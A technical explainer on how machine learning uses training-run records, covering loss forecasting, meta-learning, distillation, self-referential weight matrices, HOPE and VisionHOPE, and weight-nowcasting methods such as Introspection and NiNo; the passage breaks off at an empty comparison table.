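# Learning from training runs: how machine learning systems use their own histories, losses and internal states

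## What a training run leaves behind, and what it means to learn from it

In machine learning, a procedure adjusts the numbers in a computer program until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, instead of a programmer writing out the rules. Most current systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is one complete execution of the procedure that sets the weights, from their initial values to their final ones. People who train models usually want only the final weights and discard most of what the run produced along the way. Learning from training runs means using those leftovers as input to further learning. Research on this idea goes back at least to 1987 and now ranges from extrapolating the end of a single run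 to AI agents that study old experiments and plan new ones.

### How one run works

Suppose the program should name the animal in a photograph. The data are photographs, each with the right answer attached. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. A loss function compares each output with the right answer and returns one number, the loss, which is high for bad outputs and falls as they improve. From the loss the training program computes the gradient, which has one entry for every weight. Each entry is a slope: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. To lower the loss, the program moves every weight a short way against its slope. In the simplest method, gradient descent, the arithmetic is

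new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Each such move is called a step. The program then takes another small batch of photographs and repeats the process, thousands or millions of times. The formula is an example of an update rule, any function that turns gradients and other signals into a change of weights. Large runs mostly use more elaborate rules, such as Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses both to set the size of the step.

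A network is made of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. An internal layer's numbers for a given input, called its activations, form a feature map. In an image network, early feature maps tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to shapes such as ears. These features emerge during training without anyone programming them, and they keep changing as the weights change.

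Every so often the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Engineers want checkpoints mainly so they can resume the run after a crash.

### What survives

The run record is everything that a run leaves behind, and its parts have very different fates.

| Part of the record | What it holds | What usually happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The weights at one moment, sometimes with the update rule's running averages | Teams keep a few, often only the last |
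| Loss history | The loss at each step | Teams keep batch averages and drop the losses of single examples |
| Gradients | One slope per weight, at every step | The next step overwrites them |
| Feature maps | Internal activations for each input | The next batch overwrites them |
| Outputs and logs | Answers, settings, error messages, notes | Practice varies |

Anyone with a checkpoint and the data can recompute the feature maps and the gradient at that step, but recovering the path between two distant checkpoints requires repeating that part of the run.

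Much of the waste is due to the size of checkpoints. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a checkpoint from which a run can restart takes about 12 bytes per weight, with four for the weight and four for each of Adam's two running averages. For a model with 166.7 billion weights, each checkpoint takes 1,863 GiB. Saving every step of a 143,000-step run would fill about 286 petabytes, and the files would still record the gradients only as running averages. Teams that just want to use a model keep a much smaller copy. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the restart copy takes up 923 GB and the weights for everyday use about 225 GB.

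Even generous records omit most of a run. One public suite used in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) has 154 checkpoints up to step 143,000, or roughly one for every 930 steps. The value of such a suite depends less on the number of checkpoints than on their link to the training data. *Pythia* (2023), a family of language models built for research, used one data order for all its models, so a researcher can match any checkpoint with the exact text the run had used by then. Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), in *SwaFlow*, went further and released 386 full training states from language models of several sizes, with code that regenerates the data order from a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The regular release schedule keeps one state per 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half as often as the training program saved them.

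These are exceptions. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 language model releases on what they disclosed about pretraining, the long first phase of training on text. Only two gave the computing power used in the final run in a form that met the criteria. None of the 27 releases that offered little beyond downloadable weights gave access to the training code. At the other extreme, *Training, learning and inference* (2026) preserved nearly everything from thirteen runs of nanoGPT, a compact program for training language models, including inputs, gradients, Adam's averages and every parameter update. Saving this much is presumably practical only for small models.

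### A dataset whose items are runs

In ordinary supervised learning the dataset D consists of pairs, an input x and the right output y. Training maps the dataset to weights θ:

θ = the weights that minimise L(D; θ, ω)

In *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) use ω here for every assumption about how to learn, such as the update rule and the design of the network, and someone fixes ω in advance. Representation learning instead produces a function that maps each input x to features z = φ(x) that later tasks can use, but it learns from the same kind of data, such as photographs, sentences and recordings.

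Learning from runs uses a dataset of run records, R = {r₁, r₂, …, rₙ}. Each record may contain a run's settings, losses, checkpoints, or any other part of what it left. The dataset may have thousands of records or just one, possibly from a run still in progress. The result is a forecast of how a run will go, an update rule, a choice of data, a teaching signal for another model, or a description of the model that the run produced.

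In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) forecast a run's loss using records of past runs. They write the predicted loss as f(q, t | R), where q is the run's configuration (model size, step size, data and so on), t is how far the run has got, and R is the record of past runs, drawn from 11,091 runs in six collections. For f they used TabPFN, a model pretrained to fill in missing values in tables, and gave it the past runs as table rows without changing its weights. On seven larger runs, adding the first 20% of each run's losses to the table cut the average error in predicting the rest by 56%.

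They also froze a forecast of a public run with about 535 billion weights on 25 August 2026, when it was 3.84% complete. Over the next 14 checkpoints, the mean error was 0.0216, against 0.0576 for the project's own scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the scaling law did not use data from the start of the large run. Given only the four smaller runs, TabPFN did worse than the law, with an error of 0.0788. Scoring stopped at 14.61% of training, so the results are little evidence of how accurate the forecast is for the end of the run.

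### Two loops and a teacher

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, drops the assumption that ω is fixed. The usual formula nests one optimisation inside another. For each task i, set aside some training data Tᵢ and some validation data Vᵢ that the run does not train on. In the notation of Hospedales and colleagues, slightly simplified:

inner loop: θᵢ(ω) = the θ that minimises L-task(θ, ω, Tᵢ)

outer loop: choose the ω that minimises Σᵢ L-meta(θᵢ(ω), ω, Vᵢ)

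The inner loop is an ordinary training run. The outer loop scores ω by how well the resulting models do on the validation data, adjusts ω, and starts the runs again. ω can be the initial weights, the strength of some penalty, or even the loss function of the inner loop. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) it stands for hyperparameters, the settings that people otherwise choose by hand. The inner loop runs under ω and cannot change it. The outer loop's examples are finished learning episodes, each consisting of an algorithm, the model it trained and the model's performance, without most of what happened during the run.

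Distillation trains a student model to match the outputs or features of a teacher model. For an input x, the teacher assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible answer y, and the student assigns q(y|x). The basic loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over inputs:

L-distil = average over x of Σ p(y|x) × log [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ], summing over all answers y

The distillation loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Suppose the teacher gives a blurred photograph 0.70 for fox, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for cat, and the student gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0 + 0.05 × log 0.2, or about 0.155. An ordinary label would contain only "fox", while the teacher's probabilities also indicate that the fox is much more likely to be confused with a dog than with a cat. A common variant instead penalises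 the squared distance between the two models' feature maps.

The teacher can be any model, but distillation becomes a way of learning from a run when the teacher is a checkpoint. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a series of checkpoints in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. At step i, the student trains on text sampled from the teacher's checkpoint from step i, so it follows the teacher's path through training instead of learning only from the final model. The sum of the divergences between teacher and student at each step approximates the number of bits needed to describe the finished student.

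### Three weights and an end point

A model with one weight is enough to show how a training record can be useful. Its loss is (w − 2)²/2, so the best weight is 2 and the gradient is w − 2. Training starts at w = 10 with a step size of 0.5. The gradient there is 8, so the first step subtracts 0.5 × 8 = 4 and moves the weight to 6. The gradient is then 4, so the second step moves the weight to 4.

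Now hide the loss function and keep only the weight trajectory: 10, 6, 4. The steps were −4 and −2, so each step is r = 0.5 times the one before. If that continues, the remaining steps are −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, and they add up to −2. In general

end point = last weight + last step × r / (1 − r)

which here gives 4 − 2 = 2. The answer is exact, and it took no data and no further gradients.

Real steps are noisy because each batch is a small sample, so its gradient only approximates the gradient for the whole dataset. Suppose noise changes the third weight from 4 to 4.4. The ratio drops to 0.4 and the estimate becomes 3.33. If the third weight is 3.6 instead, the ratio is 0.6 and the estimate is 0. Noise is a bigger problem later in the run, because the steps shrink but the noise may not. For example, the weights 3, 2.5 and 2.25 also lie on the exact path. If noise changes the last one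 to 1.85, the steps grow instead of shrinking, and the formula returns 4.67, which is further from the true value than any of the three weights used to calculate it.

With many weights, the same idea becomes a weighted average of past iterates, the points the method visited. In *Regularized Nonlinear Acceleration*, Scieur, d'Aspremont and Bach (2016) trace the idea to Alexander Aitken's work of the 1920s. Their procedure finds coefficients that add up to 1 and make the same combination of the steps as small as possible. In the example, the coefficients are −1 and 2, because −1 × (−4) + 2 × (−2) = 0, and the estimate is −1 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 2.

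Scieur and colleagues show that even small perturbations can change this estimate by an arbitrarily large amount, and that the underlying equations are often close to unsolvable with as few as five past steps. To reduce this sensitivity, they penalize large coefficients. In the toy example, a penalty strength of 1 narrows the gap between the two noisy estimates from 3.33 to about 1.03. It also introduces bias. The noisy estimates become 4.54 and 3.51, and even the noise-free record gives 4 instead of 2. A weaker penalty would make the estimates more accurate but less stable.

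On classical classification problems, the method often sped up convergence tenfold. But the theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, and neural networks do not have such a loss. Later methods for forecasting network weights therefore tend to learn from earlier runs how to extrapolate.

### Whether a record can add anything

There is a serious objection to the whole enterprise. A run record is the output of a computation whose inputs are the data, the code and the random seeds. Information theory has a theorem about such outputs, the data processing inequality. Write W for whatever facts about the world are of interest, X for everything that went into the run, and Y for the record. Then

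I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing narrows down the other. Processing can make a calculation feasible or suppress noise, but, as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) puts it, it cannot "create information out of thin air". The toy example obeys the rule. The number 2 was already implicit in the loss function, and the three weights added nothing to it.

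The theorem is correct, so a model cannot learn a fact about foxes by rereading its own losses if that fact was nowhere in its inputs. But as Finzi and colleagues point out, the inequality places no limit on the observer's computing power, so it ignores how much work it takes to extract what the inputs contain. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. The rules are short, and in the sense of the theorem they already determine everything AlphaZero found, but nobody could read the openings off the rules without doing the computation. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) had similarly argued that whether computation increases information depends on who is observing. Someone who receives a run record receives the result of work that may have taken months of computer time.

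A training record also contains information about the learner that can be hard to get any other way. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 binary cells after 48 rounds of a fixed rule. They used three rules, all equally short to write down. Under rule 15, the loss fell quickly and then flattened out. Under rule 30, whose results look random, it stayed flat. Under rule 54, it kept falling slowly as training went on. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough measure of how much structure the model absorbed, and it was small for the first two rules and large for rule 54. This heuristic typically gives a value several times higher than their more rigorous estimate, but it requires only a saved loss curve.

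Checkpoints can help in the same way. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) is about predicting which problems a language model will get better at during further training by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for good outputs instead of right answers. A single checkpoint from a different family of runs predicted the gains better than the base model, as it stood before that training. The correlation was higher by 0.16 on one base model and 0.17 on the other, and the checkpoint was the better predictor on 17 of 18 held-out runs. Such a record is useful because carrying out the run itself takes a lot of computing power.

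Some of these facts are missing from the final weights. *VISTA* (2026) tracked an image classifier as it trained on photographs in 100 classes, with 40% of the labels corrupted, and found a substantial share of validation examples that only mid-run checkpoints accounted for. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracked internal features across seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and found that most changes in the population of features happened in roughly the first 7% of training.

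The objection also depends on counting everything that entered the run as input. A robot's collisions, a game opponent's moves and the results from a verifier (a check outside the model, such as a test or a proof checker) all add facts that were not in the original dataset. If the record preserves them, a later learner can use them. The same goes for a reader who has the checkpoints but has never had the data.

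### Whose run, what is read, what changes

Methods that go under similar names differ in whose run the system reads (its own, an earlier version's, or that of unrelated models), what it reads (weights, losses, gradients, feature maps, outputs or written logs), and what it changes as a result. Li and Liu read the settings and losses of other people's runs and change, at most, the choice of the next run. The extrapolation from 10, 6, 4 reads the weights of one run and changes that run's weights.

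The last question needs the most care, because a system can change what it has learned or change how it learns. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, separate the two with a pair of equations. Let x be the state of the learner, D its experience, and φ the improver, meaning the procedures that select experience, construct feedback and produce updates:

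xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ), where φₜ determines U

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here R is the operation that revises the improver, not a set of run records. Ordinary training uses only the top line and keeps φ constant. Han and colleagues count a system as recursive when it revises φ and uses the revised version in later learning. Whether the revised φ is better is a separate question, which they would test by starting both versions from the same learner with the same resources.

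In its narrow historical sense, which Hospedales and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work, "self-referential" describes networks that receive their own weights as input and predict updates for them. Other writers apply it to almost any system that uses its own output as input. From here on, self-referential learning means learning in which a system takes its own learning process as input and changes that process. "Introspection" is used even more loosely. Psychologists use it for people's reports on their own minds, programmers for code that inspects its own objects, and language model researchers for a model's statements about its internal states. Here, introspective learning means learning that takes a model's internal state or run record as input, whether that model is the learner or another one. The term does not imply awareness.

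In the one-weight example, jumping from 4 to the estimated end point 2 is introspective but not self-referential, because the update rule stays the same. The trajectory also gives the ratio 0.5. For a loss of this shape, the ratio equals 1 − step size × curvature, where curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Since the step size is 0.5, the curvature must be 1, and the ideal step size is also 1. A program that works this out and resets its own step size is self-referential, because it has changed how it learns. Its next ordinary step goes from 4 to exactly 2.

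## A network that reads and rewrites its own weights

The one-weight program reset its step size with a formula that a person wrote. Schmidhuber's 1993 paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* described a neural network that could in principle work out such formulas itself. Some of its outputs answer the task, and others change its weights, including the weights that produce the changes. Schmidhuber called the work a thought experiment and reported no trials. The design shows that such a network is possible and that gradient descent can be applied to it, but not that training would find anything useful.

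### An address for every connection

The network is recurrent, which means that it works through a sequence one time step at a time and feeds its activations from each step into the next. Special input units, the evaluation units, carry its errors. If the right value for output k at time t is dₖ(t) and the network produced oₖ(t), then at the next step

evalₖ(t+1) = dₖ(t) − oₖ(t)

or zero if there was no right value at that moment.

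Every connection also has an address made of binary digits, so a network with 1,000 connections needs ten digits. To read a weight, the network sets a group of "analysing" units to that weight's address. One step later the weight's value arrives at an input unit called val:

val(t+1) = Σ g(‖ana(t) − adr(w)‖²) × w(t), summing over all connections

Here ‖ana(t) − adr(w)‖² is the squared distance between the activations of the analysing units and the address of weight w. The function g equals 1 at distance zero and is close to zero everywhere else, so in effect only one weight contributes to the sum. To change a weight, the network sets its "modifying" units to an address, and a further unit, Δ, gives the size of the change:

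w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) × g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

Suppose four connections have the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 and the weights 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. If the analysing units have the values (1, 0), val becomes 0.8. If the modifying units have the values (0, 1) and Δ is 0.2, the second weight rises from −1.2 to −1.0 and the others stay the same.

An ordinary lookup table would do the same job, but it would jump from one weight to the next and have no slope. Because g is smooth, the training program can calculate how the total error would respond to a small change in any starting weight. That total is

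E = Σ ½ evalₖ(t+1)², summing over all outputs and time steps

The design puts an inner loop and an outer loop in the same network. The network changes its own weights during each sequence, and after the sequence gradient descent adjusts its starting weights to lower E. Schmidhuber also held each input steady for several time steps, to give the network time to read and change its weights before the next input.

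Computing the exact gradient takes a lot of computation because the method tracks how every current weight depends on every starting weight. With n connections, that makes n² numbers, or a million for a network of 1,000 connections. In Schmidhuber's derivation, the computing time per step grows as n² log n, however long the sequence is. The abstract gives n log n, which cannot be right if there are n² numbers to update. Schmidhuber also warned that the error has an unusually large number of local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck.

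The boldest claim is that, given enough time and storage, the network could compute any computable function from weights and errors to weight changes. It could therefore change how it changes itself, then change that process, and so on, "essentially without theoretical limits".

### Changing a whole matrix at once

Changing one weight at a time is slow. A practical version came out of a related idea that Schmidhuber had published in 1991, fast weights. A "slow" network, whose weights stay fixed after training, outputs changes to the weights of a second, "fast" network while the two work through a sequence. DeltaNet, a modern example, is a close relative of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Its fast weights form a matrix W that stores pairs of vectors. Multiplying W by a vector called a key returns the value stored under it. To store a new value v under key k, DeltaNet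 uses the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960:

W_new = W + β (v − Wk) kᵀ

The matrix currently returns Wk, so the term in brackets is the error. The learning rate β sets how much of the error to correct, and multiplying by kᵀ (the key written as a row) spreads the correction over the matrix.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, merged the slow and the fast network into one matrix. For each input x it produces four things at once:

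(y, k, q, b) = Wx

The prediction is y, the key is k, and q is a second vector called the query. A function called the sigmoid squeezes b into a learning rate β between 0 and 1. Another function, softmax, makes the entries of k and q positive and makes them add up to 1. The update is then

W_new = W + β (Wq − Wk) kᵀ

This is the delta rule with a target that comes from the matrix itself, namely whatever W returns for the query.

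Let the inputs have two entries, and follow only the two rows of W that produce the prediction. Say these rows are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the input is (0.5, 0.5), so the prediction is (1, 0.5). Suppose the other rows give k = (0.8, 0.2), q = (0.2, 0.8) and β = 0.5. The 2 by 2 block changes as follows:

- The value now stored under the key is (1.6, 0.2).
- The target, which the block returns for the query, is (0.4, 0.8).
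- Half of the difference is (−0.6, 0.3).
- Multiplying by the key gives a correction with rows (−0.48, −0.12) and (0.24, 0.06).
- The new rows are (1.52, −0.12) and (0.24, 1.06).

The same input now gives the prediction (0.7, 0.65). The value stored under the key has become (1.192, 0.404), about a third of the way to the target.

The same update also changes the rows that produce the key, the query and the learning rate, which in DeltaNet are slow weights and would stay fixed. Suppose the learning-rate row was (1, −1). For this input it gave b = 0, which the sigmoid turned into a learning rate of 0.5. The update changes the row to (0.52, −1.12), so the same input now gives b = −0.3 and a learning rate of about 0.43. One step has changed both what the network predicts and how strongly the next input will change its weights.

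There is a catch, which shows up when the update is rearranged:

W_new = W × [I + β (q − k) kᵀ]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves W unchanged. Every update therefore mixes the columns that W already has, and a matrix of zeros would stay zero forever. The 1993 network could set any single weight to any value. The modern matrix gives up that freedom and in return can change all its entries in one cheap operation. In their experiments Irie and colleagues used four learning rates, one each for the rows behind the prediction, the query, the key and the rates themselves.

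### What the comparison with DeltaNet isolates

Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on few-shot classification, using the handwritten characters of Omniglot and the colour photographs of Mini-ImageNet, which span 100 classes. The model receives one or five labelled images from each of five classes absent from its training data, then classifies another image. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model learns the new classes only by changing its own weights, with no gradient descent at this stage.

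| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, after a switch from Omniglot | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, before a switch to Omniglot | 50.7% | 53.5% |

On single tasks the two are nearly level. A specialised method, HyperTransformer, did better than both on Mini-ImageNet, with 53.8% and 67.1%.

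For the last two rows of the table, the model classified a continuous stream of images and received each right answer one step late. After 74 steps the stream switched from one dataset to the other without warning. Irie and colleagues take the higher score on Mini-ImageNet after the switch, 53.3% against 50.4%, as a sign of rapid adaptation. But the gap is almost the same when Mini-ImageNet comes first, before any switch, so the advantage probably doesn't come from a better response to the change of task. On Omniglot the advantage grew when that dataset came second, though only from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

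The two models differ in size as well as in self-reference. In the single-task, one-example test on Mini-ImageNet, the self-referential model had 3.6 million trainable weights and DeltaNet had 5.5 million, which if anything counts in favour of the self-referential model. The published error margins cover variation between sets of test images but not between training runs, and Irie and colleagues say that results on these tasks usually vary a lot between runs. With some random seeds, a model never did better than guessing. A gap of three points could therefore be partly due to chance.

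Irie and colleagues ran a cleaner control with video games. They trained one model on six games with randomly generated levels and scored it on levels it had not seen. The self-referential model scored 20.0. The same model without self-modification scored 15.3, and a version that discarded its weight changes at fixed intervals scored 16.1. DeltaNet scored 18.6. The standard deviations were around 2, so changing weights during play seems to help, but it is uncertain whether also changing the rule that changes them adds anything. The learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although the network could have set them anywhere from 0 to 1. The extra flexibility also slowed the model to 1,700 steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet.

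### Memories that make their own targets

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, apply the idea of a key-value memory to the training procedure too. Many update rules use momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients:

m_new = α m − step size × gradient

weight_new = weight + m_new

Behrouz and colleagues show that the first line is itself a step of gradient descent on a small inner problem whose data are the gradients. On this view, momentum is a memory that compresses part of the run record during the run. With the common setting α = 0.9, just over 40 recent gradients account for 99% of its content. If a model learns several tasks in turn, the momentum soon contains almost nothing about the early ones, and the updates can undo what the model learned from them. One of their remedies, an update rule called M3, adds a second momentum that changes more slowly. When used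 to train image classifiers, M3 reached a lower loss than two standard rules, AdamW and Muon, but took longer per step than Muon.

They also call ordinary gradient descent self-referential, because the current weights help produce the errors used to update them. That use of the word is too broad, since the update rule never changes.

HOPE, their language model, comes closer to the 1993 idea. In a Transformer, matrices that stay fixed after training turn each token into a key, a value and a query. HOPE replaces the key and value matrices with small networks, called memories, that change as the text comes in. Other memories set the learning rate η, set the retention α (how much of the old content survives an update) and store the content itself. Each memory M makes its own training target by applying itself to the current value v. If M is a single matrix, the update is

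M_new = M (αI − η k kᵀ) − η (Mk − Mv) kᵀ

The last term moves the memory's response to the key towards its response to the value. HOPE itself uses two-layer networks instead of single matrices. This self-modifying part feeds into a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, so that slowly changing blocks can keep information that fast ones have lost.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. HOPE averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans, an earlier design with a single adaptive memory, and 53.4% for a Transformer. HOPE also scored perfectly on a set of formal-language tasks, such as judging whether a string contains an even number of ones. The Transformer failed several of these tasks completely. The matrix of Irie and colleagues also scored perfectly on them, but its training must process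 a sequence one step at a time. The Transformer was better at recalling details from a text, scoring 67.3% on one test to HOPE's 41.9%.

Some of this is due to self-modification, since accuracy drops when the model is less able to change how it encodes its input. In their ablation study, Behrouz and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.1% when they kept the value projection fixed while the model read. It fell to 56.9% when they fixed the key projection, and to 57.3% when they removed the chain of blocks. None of these variants removed only the self-made targets, so the contribution of those targets is unknown.

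HOPE's best-known results, on continual learning, support the use of memories that update at different speeds, but provide little evidence about networks that rewrite their own learning rules. In one test, a model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in its context. An ordinary language model lost most of its ability when it learned both in sequence, while a HOPE variant with three extra levels of memory came close to the scores it got when learning each language separately. But this variant used standard attention in place of the self-modifying part. Behrouz and colleagues add that forgetting is not "solved" in general.

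### Keeping the feedback under control

In September 2026 Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, carried the self-modifying part over to images. Their network scans an image in four directions and updates five memories as it goes, for content, key, value, learning rate and retention. Each memory is a single matrix or a single row, so the HOPE update simplifies to

M_new = M × [αI − η k kᵀ − η (k − v) kᵀ]

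As in the 2022 matrix, an update only mixes existing columns. The bracket is also the same for all five memories, so they undergo the same transformation at each step, though they start from different values.

If the bracket enlarges the memories, the larger memories can produce a still larger update at the next step. Peng and colleagues found that training broke down early on without a limit on this feedback. They use a fixed formula to cap the step size from the learning-rate memory, which guarantees that the memories never grow in overall size while the network scans an image.

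On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the largest version classified 85.6% of images correctly, slightly more than the 85.5% achieved by the best competitors of similar size. A more informative experiment froze some of a smaller model's memories while it processed each image. The model reached 82.3% with everything adaptive, 81.9% with the key and value memories fixed, and 82.0% with the learning-rate and retention memories fixed. With all four fixed, so that only the content could change, it still reached 81.7%. Letting the model change how it learns therefore raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about 300 of the 50,000 test images.

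### How many levels there are in practice

Schmidhuber wrote that the 1993 design embeds a chain of "meta-networks" in a single network, each level able to change the one below. This is true of what the architecture can represent, but in all four systems ordinary gradient descent still sets the starting weights, and the changes a network then makes to its own weights are temporary.

| System | What changes during a sequence | What gradient descent sets | When the changes are lost |
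|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 network | Every weight | The starting value of every weight | At the next training sequence |
| 2022 matrix | The self-referential matrices | Their starting values and all other layers | At the next episode |
| HOPE, self-modifying part | Content, key, value, learning-rate and retention memories | Their starting values and the query matrix | When the context ends |
| VisionHOPE | The same five kinds of memory | Their starting values, the query matrix and all other layers | At the next image |

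By this measure, the newest systems are less self-referential than the oldest, because their own updates never change the query matrix. People also fixed the form of every update, whether it is an address lookup, the delta rule or a cap on the step size. For speed, HOPE and VisionHOPE also compute the keys, values and learning rates for a whole chunk of the input from the memories as they were at the start of the chunk, so a change in how the network learns has no effect until the next chunk. In VisionHOPE, a chunk is a full row or column of the image.

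Gradient descent decides what kind of learner the network becomes, which matters more than its choice of starting weights, since any learner has to start somewhere. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) showed this with the 2022 matrix in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*. They presented two tasks in sequence, A and then B, and trained the starting weights to do well on three things: A after learning A, B after learning both, and A again after learning both. When they left out the third, the network's accuracy on A dropped to about 20%, the level of guessing, as soon as it had learned B. When they included it, the network kept what it knew about A. Although the network could rewrite every entry of its matrices, it protected old knowledge only after people had put that aim into the outer loop's loss.

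With the aim in place, the method worked well on a small scale. On a benchmark that presents the ten handwritten digits two at a time, the network ended with 84.3% accuracy over all ten. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 79.0%, and plain gradient descent reached 19.5%. The method did much worse on harder images. Even when built on a pretrained image model, it got 68.3% on a simplified version of another benchmark. Other methods that use pretrained models get 84% to 87% on the full version.

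A related worry in the 2022 work is that nothing guarantees self-modifications will preserve the network's training objective in the long run. For now, frequent resets limit how far a network can drift, but they also prevent improvements from accumulating. If the network finds a better learning rate halfway through a sequence, it loses that rate at the end. The next sequence benefits only if gradient descent has moved the starting weights in the same direction during training. After training, gradient descent no longer updates those weights, so nothing carries over. The optimizer's own memory is usually lost as well. Behrouz and colleagues point out that its momentum is dropped when pretraining ends.

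## Forecasting weights from the histories of earlier runs

A network can also learn from the weight trajectories of other, finished runs. It may then be able to predict where the weights of a new run are heading, which would let the new run skip some of the steps in between. What the forecaster has learned stays available for every later run, whereas the changes HOPE makes to itself disappear at the end of a sequence.

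In *Introspection*, Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) tried to forecast weights from the histories of earlier runs. They had noticed that most weights barely change during training, while the few that change a lot tend to rise or fall in a regular way. This pattern looked similar across tasks, layers and update rules, which suggested that a forecaster trained on one network might work on others.

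### Four values in, one value out

The Introspection network forecasts one weight at a time. At step t of a run, it takes the weight's values at steps 0, 0.4t, 0.7t and t, passes them through 40 hidden units, and predicts the value at step 2t. At step 3,000, for example, it uses the values from steps 0, 1,200, 2,100 and 3,000 to predict the value at step 6,000. The training program replaces every weight with its forecast and then returns to ordinary gradient descent. Most of the runs had between two and four of these jumps.

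All the forecaster's training examples, about 0.8 million weight histories, came from a single run on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Sinha and colleagues then used the forecaster on other networks without retraining it. One MNIST network reached 98.22% accuracy after 20,000 steps, compared with 97.22% without jumps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85.7% after about 28,000 steps instead of 40,000. The reduction was smaller for AlexNet, an image network trained on the much larger ImageNet, which took 179,000 steps instead of 196,000. An unfinished run of Inception v1, a later ImageNet network, suggested a reduction of over 40%.

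The CIFAR-10 figure depends heavily on the chosen target. In a related comparison, ordinary training reached 85.29% accuracy after 26,500 of its 40,000 steps and gained only 0.4 points in the rest. When accuracy rises this slowly, a slight lead looks like a large reduction in steps. The learning rate, or step size, also stayed constant, because it was due to fall only after 350 epochs (passes through the training data) and the run lasted about 100. Most modern recipes lower the learning rate during a run, which by itself brings a late gain in accuracy.

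Accuracy often dropped just after a jump and recovered within a few steps. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to forecasting each weight independently. Suppose a signal is multiplied by two weights in a row, which should be 3 and 4, for a product of 12. If both forecasts are 10% too high, the product is about 14.5, which is 21% too high. Separate forecasts cannot lower one weight to make up for an error in the other, but gradient descent can, so a few ordinary training steps correct the product.

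A forecasting network that had learned from an earlier run could jump much further ahead than simple curves could without ruining the network being trained. When Sinha and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to each weight's recent values, the run diverged after a few jumps if they extended the line more than about 10% beyond the current step. A parabola with a carefully chosen jump length nearly matched the forecasting network on MNIST, with 99.19% accuracy against 99.21%. However, some of its jumps cut accuracy to as little as 9.8%, the level of guessing, and training often never recovered.

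### Periodic jumps and a graph of neurons

Jinhyeok Jang and colleagues introduced weight nowcaster networks in 2023, where "nowcasting" means predicting the near future. Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues describe two main changes from the 2017 design in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (2024).

The first change is scaling. The nowcaster divides a weight's recent values by their range, predicts the coming change on that scale, and multiplies the prediction by the range. A weight that goes 10, 6, 4 and one that goes 0.010, 0.006, 0.004 both become 1.67, 1, 0.67, so the same rule applies to both. The second change is a fixed schedule, so nobody has to pick the jump points by hand. Adam trains the model for five epochs, the nowcaster predicts the weights five epochs ahead, and the cycle repeats.

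The nowcaster still treated each weight separately. Giving it a single list of all the weights would not have helped much, because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million possible orders.

NiNo, the method of Knyazev and colleagues, avoids this problem by using a graph in which neurons are the nodes and weights are the edges. Each edge carries the weight's last five saved values, taken 200 steps apart. A graph neural network then updates every node by averaging messages from its neighbours, so the order of the neighbours does not matter. After three rounds, it outputs a forecast for each edge, taking the surrounding connections into account.

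Attention layers in transformers split neurons into parallel groups called heads. Neurons can be swapped within a head but not between heads, and the graph has to reflect this. On one language task, NiNo saved 12.8% of the steps with a graph that ignored this restriction and 48.9% with the corrected graph.

Knyazev and colleagues trained NiNo on about 1.6 million checkpoints from 1,000 small runs. NiNo forecasts the weights once every 1,000 steps, and it forecasts further ahead early in a run than later. They counted how many fewer steps a run needed to match the validation result of Adam or its variant AdamW. The table compares NiNo with the 2023 nowcaster and with a straight line fitted to each weight's last five values.

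| Task | Weights in the model | Straight line | 2023 nowcaster | NiNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
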